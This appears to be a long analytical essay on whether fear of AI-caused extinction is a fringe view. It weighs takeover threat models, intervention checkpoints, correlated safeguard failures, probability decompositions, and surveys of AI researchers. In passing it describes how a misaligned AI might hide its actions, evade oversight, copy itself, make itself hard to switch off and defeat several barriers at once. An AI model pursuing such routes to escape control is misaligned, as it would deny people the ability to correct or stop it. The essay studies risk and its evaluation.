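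Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. To cause extinction this way, an AI system would have to get the gases made without international monitors stopping it, which is hard to imagine while people still run the chemical industry.

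Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely difficult to bring about and could not happen by accident, but that it isn't absurd to think AI could do it. The system would need to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after society had collapsed. He thinks someone could build a system with all these capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. He opposes shutting down AI development because people would lose its benefits. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better disease surveillance and more AI safety research.

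The RAND study applies to an AI system that attacks while people still run the world. The discussion under *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, considers an AI system that has already taken control. Past genocides show that whoever has complete control over a population can destroy it even with simple technology, and an AI system that nobody could remove would have no need to hurry. An isolated village that might hide from a plague for several years couldn't hide from the world's rulers for a thousand. Takeover is therefore the harder step, and extinction might follow easily or might never happen. RAND didn't ask about permanent disempowerment, which would also be an existential catastrophe.

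### Many chances to stop it

Critics who accept that a superintelligent system could be dangerous often reply that people would have plenty of opportunities to stop it. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and reconstruct it roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI system could threaten humanity only after the world had passed several checkpoints.
2. These include building the system, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down.
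3. At each checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

On this argument, people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions. In *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker's advice about a malevolent and tamperproof Doomsday Computer was "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice an AI system exterminating them and turn off the computers. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because of what malicious people might do with it.

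Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would work after superintelligence arrives. By definition, such a system would be better than people at planning and persuasion. It could earn money in financial markets, break into networks, and store copies of itself in many places. It might also become so embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would hurt everyone. Much of this follows from their definition, and Grace would want to know how a system gets from being clever to having money, access and copies of itself. But the argument is a fair reply to Schmidt, who assumed that the system would wait for someone to switch it off.

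They see more promise in deciding not to build such a system, provided that people can recognise when that decision is needed and will act together. Both conditions are doubtful. New abilities have sometimes surprised developers, who still understand little about how their models work. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined. Anthropic's six-week delay in 2026 is some progress because it shows that a company can stop briefly and voluntarily, but six weeks is a short time to solve alignment.

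The International AI Safety Report judged in 2026 that existing systems could not cause a loss of control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says that to do so they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut them down. Researchers can test for all of these abilities, though imperfectly, so people can at least watch for some of the warning signs.

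The argument's conclusion is that people *can* prevent a catastrophe. How likely they are to do so depends on whether their safeguards fail separately or together. Suppose that five barriers stand between a misaligned system and something vital, and that each stops 90% of attempts. If the barriers are independent, an attempt gets past all of them with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

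or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that one shared cause disables all five. The probability becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.05,

or about 1 in 20, which is 5,000 times higher. A sixth barrier that depended on the same cause would make almost no difference. Cutting the chance of the shared failure from 5% to 1% would make the system five times safer.

Repeated attempts make success more likely even when the barriers are independent. If each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is about 1% over a thousand attempts and 63% over 100,000. A safeguard that looks excellent against one rogue agent may therefore be inadequate for an industry that runs millions of agents.

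It is easy to think of causes that could make several barriers fail together. One human decision can remove several of them, as happened in UK AISI's July exercise. Monitors can have the same blind spots as the models they supervise, as Anthropic found after the Mythos 5 incident. A company that thought a rival was about to win, or a government at war, might drop several safeguards in the same week.

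The AI system could also be the shared cause that makes several safeguards fail together. A lock and an alarm will rarely break by chance on the same night, but a burglar who has studied the house will plan for both. Estimates that treat failures as independent come from engineering, where parts don't plan ways around the safeguards.

Shared causes can also help people. After a frightening accident that everyone survived, companies and governments might strengthen all five barriers at once. Anyone who expects takeover attempts to fail a few times before one succeeds is relying on this response, which seems reasonable to hope for as long as the early failures are visible and small.

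### Losing control without a checkpoint

Most of the checkpoints are noticeable events, such as a request for access or an attempt to shut the system down. In January 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and several colleagues described a way of losing control, which they called gradual disempowerment, that could happen without any such event and without any AI system plotting it. Governments look after citizens partly because they need people's taxes, work and cooperation. Companies need customers and staff. If AI systems came to do most of the work and make most of the decisions, these institutions would have less reason to serve people, and people would have less power to make them do so.

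People could have a good reason to continue past every step towards an automated economy, though Richards and colleagues count each step as a natural checkpoint. Suppose institutions hand over to AI each year a twentieth of the decisions that people still make. Each change is small and probably saves money. After fifty years, people make only about 8% of the decisions they started with, and nobody can say in which year they should have stopped.

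A slow process leaves time for elections, strikes and new laws. People have also taken power back from institutions that once seemed immovable, but they usually did it by withholding labour or refusing to fight, which would matter less if machines did the work and the fighting. Grace's point about wages suggests that if the owners of AI systems collect what the systems earn, power may pass to a small number of people before it passes to any machine. RAND could count warheads and survivors, but nobody has a comparable calculation of how permanent that concentration of power would be.

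### Multiplying the steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to calculate the probability of an AI takeover. His 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* divided the argument into six steps. He estimated the probability of each step happening by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
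| --- | --- | --- |
| People can build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its strategic situation | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
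| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. People still quote that figure, but in 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Someone who otherwise agrees with Carlsmith could account for the recent speed of AI progress by treating the first two steps in the table as certain. Keeping the other four the same gives 9.9%, roughly double Carlsmith's estimate. Reaching Alexander's one in three, or a fraction of 1%, requires disagreeing with Carlsmith about alignment or about whether a takeover would succeed.

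Splitting an argument into steps makes it easier to criticise, but it can also bias the final probability downwards. Few people like to give any step more than 90%, and the product shrinks with every step they add. Ten steps that each seem 80% likely come to 11%. Each estimate should also assume that the earlier steps have happened, which people find hard to do. Carlsmith's 40% for permanent disempowerment is meant for a world where misaligned systems have already escaped control and caused enormous damage, but a reader may give the figure that feels right for today's world. A list of steps also usually covers only one route to catastrophe and leaves out others, such as gradual disempowerment. Yudkowsky calls this pattern the multiple-stage fallacy.

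The same method can also make extinction look likely. Suppose that humanity survives only if researchers solve alignment in time, every leading company applies the solution, nobody steals a dangerous model, and nobody builds one on purpose. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met, humanity has a 41% chance of surviving. Whichever outcome an author breaks into steps, disaster or safety, tends to look unlikely, so it helps to do the calculation both ways.

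### Superforecasters and specialists

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of various catastrophes by 2100. The participants exchanged arguments for months and were rewarded for good forecasts and for persuading others. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were about 2% and 12%. The debate barely brought the two groups closer.

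Neither group clearly deserves more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers became known within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. The experts knew more about AI, but people who already fear a technology are more likely to make a career of studying its dangers.

A 2025 follow-up compared the tournament's short-term forecasts with events and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. Yet participants who did better on short-term questions were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction. The superforecasters' mistakes undermine their low estimate of extinction risk only to the extent that it assumed slow progress. If it relied mostly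 on the difficulty of killing everyone, they may have had good reasons for it, and RAND's study gives some of them.

### Whether p(doom) means anything

Some critics reject all such numbers. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economics writer Tim Harford mocks people for making up a number instead of working through a tangled question. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, introduces an interview with Pinker by asking where such "precise-sounding estimates" come from.

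The numbers also change as people repeat them. Hubinger was talking about the next decade, but Shendruk's article gives his deadline as 2030. *On AI Doom* reports that Hinton puts the risk at 50%, whereas most accounts say 10–20%. Hinton has used both figures. The higher one is his own impression, and the lower one takes into account that other experts are less worried.

A sceptic can look to earlier predictions of doom for data. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, quotes several. After the First World War, a British prime minister declared that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought the world was moving unavoidably towards nuclear war. *On AI Doom* reviews the record and finds fewer good parallels than one might expect. Scientists who worried about genetic engineering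 in the 1970s paused their work, agreed on precautions and resumed. Experts never seriously believed that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would swallow the Earth. Only nuclear weapons caused comparable, lasting fear among specialists, and the essay gives much of the credit for humanity's survival to the people who worked to prevent a war.

This history is a good reason to distrust confident prophecies, but it can't show that the risk is tiny. People can only look back on a past in which humanity survived, so they would see the same record whether earlier dangers had been negligible or humanity had been lucky. The academic review *Extinction of the human species* acknowledges "deep uncertainty" throughout the subject but concludes that extinction cannot be ruled out.

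The critics are right that a p(doom) is usually little more than a gut feeling. The trouble is that refusing to give a number doesn't remove the need to make decisions, and every decision treats the risk as either large enough to act on or too small. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year would cost a million lives, because new medicines would arrive later, and would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, the delay saves more lives than it costs if

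0.1 × *p* × 8 billion > 1 million,

which means whenever *p*, the risk of extinction, is above 0.125%. The median superforecaster's 0.38% and Hubinger's 10% both pass that test, so the two could agree on the delay while disagreeing enormously about the danger. If the delay cost ten million lives, the threshold would rise to 1.25%. Hubinger would still want to wait, and the superforecaster would carry on.

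## What surveys of AI researchers show about how common the concern is

Hubinger and the superforecasters belong to small and unusual groups, so their estimates can't show how common the concern is among AI researchers. Thousands of researchers have answered surveys, including two large ones from 2024. In one, 3% named existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI. In the other, more than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a comparable loss of power. These results are compatible because a researcher can think AI might cause such a catastrophe and still worry more about something else.

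### The single greatest worry

The 3% comes from a University College London (UCL) survey run from 20 June to 22 July 2024 and reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). The team emailed invitations to 99,516 people, chosen at random from a list of people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, and offered no payment. The paper gives a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The team analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the number invited. More than three quarters of these respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

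One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The researchers read the answers and sorted them into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk got 3.4%, or about 126 answers, and "alignment and control" got 4.0%.

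O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and worry mainly about how people use it. Karanam goes further in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* and answers the question in the headline with "Our survey suggests not".

That answer doesn't follow from the result. No worry reached 11%, so if the 3.4% for existential risk meant that the other 96.6% were unconcerned about it, then 95.5% would be unconcerned about bias and nearly 99% about environmental damage. Many people evidently worry about a harm without naming it first. When the team offered a list of possible harms, the use of data without consent was among the three that researchers chose most often, yet only 4.0% of the free answers were about privacy and 1.1% about training data.

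The 3.4% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how many researchers consider the danger substantial. A researcher might give AI a 10% chance of ending humanity within a century but think more often about the fake videos circulating this week. Another might put the risk at 0.5% but name it as their top concern because eight billion lives are at stake.

The survey is still good evidence about priorities. O'Donovan and colleagues accurately report in their abstract that only 3% of researchers "prioritise" existential risks. People can reasonably cite the survey to argue that extinction takes up more of the public debate than most AI researchers would give it.

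### Why the categories don't add up

Someone who thinks 3.4% is too low might add the 4.0% for alignment and control to get 7.4%. Adding "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) gives 10.4%. These sums may count some people twice, because an answer could belong to as many as three categories, and the percentages for all the categories add up to about 137%.

Some answers fell into more than one category, so adding the categories' percentages can count an answer twice. The four categories about how people use AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) add up to 26.8%, but O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of them. They give no combined figure for the four categories about powerful AI. That figure must lie between 4.0%, if every answer in the three smaller categories was also about alignment and control, and 10.4%, if no answer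 was in more than one of the four.

The boundaries between categories are also uncertain. One respondent feared that people would make "increasingly high-stakes decisions" with AI without knowing whether it was aligned with their interests. The team counted this under alignment and control, though it could apply to an AI takeover or to a hospital's software. The team might count a fear that terrorists would use AI to design a plague under malicious use, even if the plague could end civilisation.

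Karanam, who categorised most of the answers, acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the categories and that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story". The proportion was the same in universities and industry, and a slightly larger group worried about alignment and control. Karanam thinks the language of existential risk has grown from a "niche, Silicon Valley ideology" into a more mainstream way of thinking about AI.

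Answers also varied with expectations about the technology. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AGI was inevitable and 24% disagreed, though the team didn't define the term. Of those who thought it inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. The second group was more likely to worry about hype (10% compared with 2%). The survey ran in the summer of 2024, before AI solved famous math problems and agents attacked real companies, so the proportions may have changed.

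### Asking for a probability

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, asks researchers directly how likely a catastrophe is. It surveyed 352 people in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. For the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% responded.

Each respondent was randomly assigned one of three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

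| Cause named in the question | Time limit | Share of respondents asked | Median answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | None | About half | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | About a quarter | 10% |
| Future AI advances | The next 100 years | About a quarter | 5% |

Depending on the version of the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. The means, roughly 14% to 19%, were higher than the medians because some respondents gave very large numbers. On a separate question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, was also 5%. That median had not changed since 2016, although AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions that Zhang and colleagues got 2% with a similar question.

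The 10% median in the table, for the question about losing control of AI, is twice the median for the broader question. This is odd because losing control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording seems to have influenced what came to mind. One of the three 2022 medians was also 10%, and the other two were 5%.

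The researchers' forecasts of when AI will reach human level are even less consistent. In 2023 they gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but an even chance that machines would be able to do every occupation only by 2116. The two achievements are similar, yet the dates are 69 years apart. People who publish good AI papers are evidently not reliable forecasters of AI, and they have since greatly underestimated its progress in mathematics.

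*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the results of AI Impacts' 2024 survey. Alexander reports that over half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. In 2023 a majority gave that answer to only one of the three versions of the question.

The change may be smaller than it sounds. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% and 10%, so a modest rise in concern can move many of them from 5% to 10%. The share of researchers who answer at least 10% could then rise from four in ten to more than half, even though most researchers were only slightly more worried than before.

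### Optimists who give a real chance of disaster

Many of the researchers who give such probabilities are hopeful about AI overall. AI Impacts found that 68% of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good outcome.

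The UCL survey found that 87% of researchers believed AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. Researchers in the 87% could still take extinction seriously, just as a patient can agree to an operation with a 5% chance of death because the expected benefit is worth it. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, who found that the largest group, 40.9%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

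More than half of the 2023 respondents also thought AI's effect on misinformation deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. These researchers are largely the same people who give extinction a real chance, so headlines reporting either concern can be accurate.

### Who answers the survey

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that AI Impacts' framing of its 2023 survey and the group's links to effective altruism may have biased the survey towards alarm. If worried researchers were more willing to take part, the results would exaggerate how common the worry is.

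A response rate of 15% leaves a lot of room for nonresponse bias. If 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, they would make up only 6% of the people AI Impacts invited. The true share would be 6% if everybody who ignored the invitation thought the risk was negligible, and 91% if they were all worried. Neither extreme is plausible, but ruling them out takes some knowledge of why people did or didn't answer.

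In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace gives some reasons to doubt that the survey mainly attracted researchers already worried about AI risk. The invitation gave the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. AI Impacts paid participants, typically $50, to attract people with no special interest in the topic. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few left when extinction came up.

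Grace's best evidence comes from a question about how much respondents had previously thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about it only "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same median as everyone else. Only 10.3% called the topic a particular interest. The median therefore doesn't depend on committed AI safety researchers, even if they were more likely to respond.

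This is a strong reply to the suspicion that enthusiasts inflated the result. It is a weaker reply to the concern that researchers who find the subject ridiculous might recognise the organisers and delete the email, because those researchers would also be missing from the group that had thought little about the subject. Grace knows of a few such people, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they might make up around 10% of those who didn't respond.

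If that is right, and everyone else resembles the respondents, the share giving at least a 10% chance would fall from 40% to about 37%. For the share to fall to 10%, nearly 90% of the people who didn't respond would have to be dismissive. Some bias is likely, but it would have to be very large for the concern to be a fringe opinion among researchers.

### Who asks the questions

O'Donovan and colleagues object less to the sample than to the approach, in which an organisation focused on existential risk asked researchers to predict the future as if they had privileged knowledge of it. They think asking for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are and leaves no room to frame the risks differently. They prefer to let people name their own concerns.

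This point has some merit, because a person who has never thought about extinction can still type a number when a survey asks for one. But open questions can understate concern, because people mention only what is on their minds at that moment. AI Impacts also asked half of its respondents about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before mentioning extinction.

Grace responds to suspicions about the survey's funding by saying that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please funders. Much of the survey's money goes to the participants, and she thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias if the aim were to create it. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of rigging the answers. It doesn't settle concerns about the choice of questions, since people who worry about extinction will naturally ask about it even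 without pressure from funders.

The UCL team also has a viewpoint. It begins its paper from the idea that a few powerful voices dominate the debate, and recommends working on present risks instead of speculating about future ones. Grace criticises the UCL survey for its lower response rate and for not reporting any effort to measure or reduce the bias this might cause. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are unlikely to be perfectly representative. Both surveys can be useful even though neither team is neutral, but readers should be wary of each team's preferred summary.

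### What a researcher means by 5%

Grace discusses another objection that would be more damaging if it were right. People unused to thinking about tiny probabilities may write 5% when they mean something far smaller. Karger and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving one group examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asking for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

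Grace replies that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. But many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and they can't all have been trying to express a tiny chance. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers than those who hadn't, whereas we would expect them to give lower numbers if the objection were right.

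This shows that researchers who answered 5% probably didn't mean "practically zero". It doesn't show that the researchers had a settled belief before AI Impacts asked them. Together with the odd result about losing control, the experiment suggests that many people made up a number on the spot and could have made up a different one. The surveys are good evidence that AI researchers don't dismiss the possibility of catastrophe, but poor evidence of how likely it is.

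Grace uses the results in much the same way. She writes that people have often assumed that nobody working in AI fears an existential catastrophe, which would be very reassuring if it were true. Even unreliable guesses are enough to refute the assumption.

She also admits nobody knows which catastrophes the respondents had in mind. The question combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, and some respondents wrote about outcomes other than extinction. Newspapers that reported a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore claimed more than the researchers said. The combination is appropriate for existential risk in the broader sense, but someone who answers 10% might think literal extinction accounts for only a small part of that.

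A chatbot's answer isn't an independent check on these numbers. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 question. Kauk warns that their answers probably reflect their training text, including the published surveys, and their developers' alignment choices.

### What researchers want done

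Questions about policy avoid some of these problems because respondents can say what they want without estimating a probability. In 2016, 47% of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey wanted the field to prioritize AI safety more. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported 68% in a similar survey. AI Impacts found 70% in 2023 and, according to Alexander, 72% in 2024. Most of the rise therefore came before ChatGPT made AI a subject of everyday conversation.

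Researchers can want more safety research without fearing extinction, however. The 2021 survey defined safety broadly enough to include making AI systems more robust and trustworthy, which would appeal to someone who only wanted fewer errors in medical software. The results do show that most researchers don't regard safety work as something outsiders have imposed on their field.

Researchers are more divided about speed. Tech Brew (2025) reported that about four in ten respondents to the UCL survey opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% supported it. Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to support rapid development and to see more benefits than risks overall, but they were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry.

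Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle takes this as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. The two surveys do not establish a trend, because opposing the fastest possible development is a milder position than wanting it slower than it is now. A researcher might also want to slow down because of jobs or the concentration of power, without fearing extinction.

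### Why specialists disagree

A smaller survey examined the reasons for the disagreement. Its author emailed 1,090 people with experience in AI or machine learning, most of whom had published papers at a leading conference, and 111 answered. The respondents fell into two broad camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence.

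The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. AI safety advocates might conclude that knowing the arguments would change sceptics' minds, but the lack of concern could instead explain the unfamiliarity, since people have little reason to learn the vocabulary of a subject they find implausible. In AI Impacts' much larger sample, researchers who had hardly thought about the matter had the same median answer as everyone else, which suggests that familiarity makes less difference than the advocates hope.

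People who work on AI safety give much higher numbers. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting of AI safety leaders asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. They were attending a meeting about existential risk, so they are not a representative sample of AI experts.

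Still, a median of 25% means that at least half of the safety leaders put the chance of such a catastrophe this century at 25% or lower. The belief that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, seems to be a minority view even among them. Refuting that belief does not refute what most of these leaders think, let alone what the typical AI researcher thinks.

Experts become more alarmed when catastrophe is defined more broadly and the time frame is shorter. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study that questioned 272 experts from around the world in three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. A severe financial crash could cause losses that large without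 killing anyone, so these estimates are weak evidence about existential risk. The five risks the experts rated most severe included both dangerous capabilities and false information, which is another sign that people can be concerned about both.

### Which meanings of "fringe" fit the figures

The surveys asked different people different things, so a comparison has to keep each result with its question.

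| Survey | When people answered | Who answered | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 2,778 authors at leading AI venues | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Median 5% or 10%; between 38% and 51% gave at least 10% |
| AI Impacts | 2024 | 1,580 authors at leading AI venues | Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Over half gave at least 10% |
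| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 3,718 authors of AI papers | The one thing that worries them most | 3.4% existential risk; 4.0% alignment and control |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Late 2025 | 272 international experts | Probability of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 | More than 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Meeting of AI safety leaders | February 2026 | 59 attendees | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |

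If "fringe" means that few experts believe AI could cause an existential catastrophe, the survey figures show that the concern isn't fringe. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher put the risk at 5%, forty times the 0.125% that would justify a one-year delay resulting in a million deaths. Even if the 5% is unreliable as a forecast, researchers who give such answers don't regard the danger as absurd.

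The description is fair for two narrower groups. Few researchers name existential risk as their greatest worry about AI, and those who consider catastrophe nearly certain are probably fewer still. An advocate who says AI experts expect humanity to die misrepresents them as badly as a sceptic who says only 3% are concerned.

AI researchers are divided over the concern, and as a group they don't endorse the most alarming forecasts. In 2023, for two of the three versions of the question, at least half of the respondents gave a probability of 5% or less. Many AI researchers think the risk is about 1%, and many others think it is about 20%.

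The surveys show that the concern isn't now confined to one narrow social circle. Researchers who had barely considered the subject gave the same median answer as the rest, and existential risk was as common a main worry in universities as in industry. The surveys are less informative about whether the concern came from such a circle, because they don't show where people got the idea or who paid to spread it.

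## Whether concern comes from a small network, and whether that matters

The fear that machines will overpower people is older than the organisations that now work on it. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that as machines became more efficient, "the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer". For the next forty years almost nobody worked on the problem full time, and many of the people who later made it their profession knew one another. Critics who call the concern a fringe belief often mean that a few communities developed it, a few donors paid to spread it, and people who share employers, forums and friends keep repeating it.

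### How a small community built the field

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) give a careful version of this account in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They describe a community that has grown since the early 2000s around effective altruism, AGI, existential risk and longtermism (the view that people should give great weight to the far future). It overlaps with the rationalists, who gathered on forums such as LessWrong to discuss how to reason better. Ahmed and colleagues argue that these circles have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

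They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads books like Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and follows debates on online forums about how AI will shape humanity's future. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company, and in the evenings reads safety papers posted on the same forums. The people who supplied the books, career advice and research all shared the same concern, although nobody deceived the student.

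Ahmed and colleagues examine four activities that hold the community together: forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. Each can strengthen the others. For example, a forecast that AGI will arrive soon makes a safety career look urgent, and a prize draws newcomers to questions the community already considers important.

People inside the movement describe its origins similarly. On the Effective Altruism Forum, guneyusulasturker writes that AI safety "emerged from the EA community", which made the first significant efforts to build the field.

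The field is still small. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025, by adding up the staff of known organisations, that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of the 1,100 did technical research. By comparison, the UCL survey sent invitations to almost 100,000 people who had posted AI papers.

Its money has come from even fewer people. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has been the largest donor for most of the field's history. It mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, is another major donor. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried briefly joined them. Ahmed and colleagues write that the Future Fund, a grant-maker attached to his exchange FTX, strengthened the community and its influence on how outsiders think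 about AI. The fund dissolved when FTX went bankrupt that year, but the community carried on.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* adds that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities. That freed them from some of academia's problems but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths. Academic peer review is slow and conservative, but it often sends a paper to someone who dislikes its conclusion. Forum readers who mostly share the writer's assumptions may find small errors quickly but never question those assumptions.

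The claim that concern comes from a small network is most persuasive as a warning against counting the same opinion several times. When members of one community take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, their shared view starts to look like a conclusion that several institutions reached separately, even if everyone involved is sincere. Ahmed and colleagues describe this dispersal.

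Their study explains how the community sustains its beliefs, and they consider that essential for evaluating them. The explanation isn't enough on its own, because a young field that had discovered a real danger would also have forums, career advisers, conferences and a few early donors. The community is also less uniform than their account might suggest. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which interviewed 17 specialists, found them more divided on many important questions than an outsider might infer. The interviewer asked them to answer from their own understanding instead of deferring to colleagues, a sensible precaution in a small field.

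### The "TESCREAL" critique

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres are more hostile, and they criticise the community's values. In a 2024 paper they introduced the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, Cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance people, for instance by letting them live indefinitely. Extropians hope for limitless improvement, singularitarians for superintelligent machines, and Cosmists for a civilisation spread through space.

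*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents Gebru and Torres's paper as an answer to how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind that goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. In *TESCREAL*, Torres dates the TESCREAL movement to the early 1990s and says it became enormously influential in Silicon Valley around 2015.

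On this account, the people racing to build AGI and many of those who fear it belong to one tradition. That would help explain why the same executives promise utopia and warn of extinction. Someone who has spent years among people who expect superintelligence to bring either paradise or ruin may give too little thought to the possibility that it will bring neither, or won't arrive.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan questions whether the label is informative, since the beliefs it covers are only loosely connected. An effective altruist may spend a career on malaria nets without any interest in living forever. People inside the supposed bundle also disagree about whether to build superintelligence as fast as possible or to ban it, so we can't predict from the label which side somebody will take.

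The link to eugenics is a reason to ask whose future longtermists want to protect and what they mean by a better human being, but it has no bearing on whether an AI system would resist being switched off. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, who developed the statistical concept of correlation, were both committed eugenicists, and correlation is still a valid method. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

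### Employees and company heads who want a way to slow down

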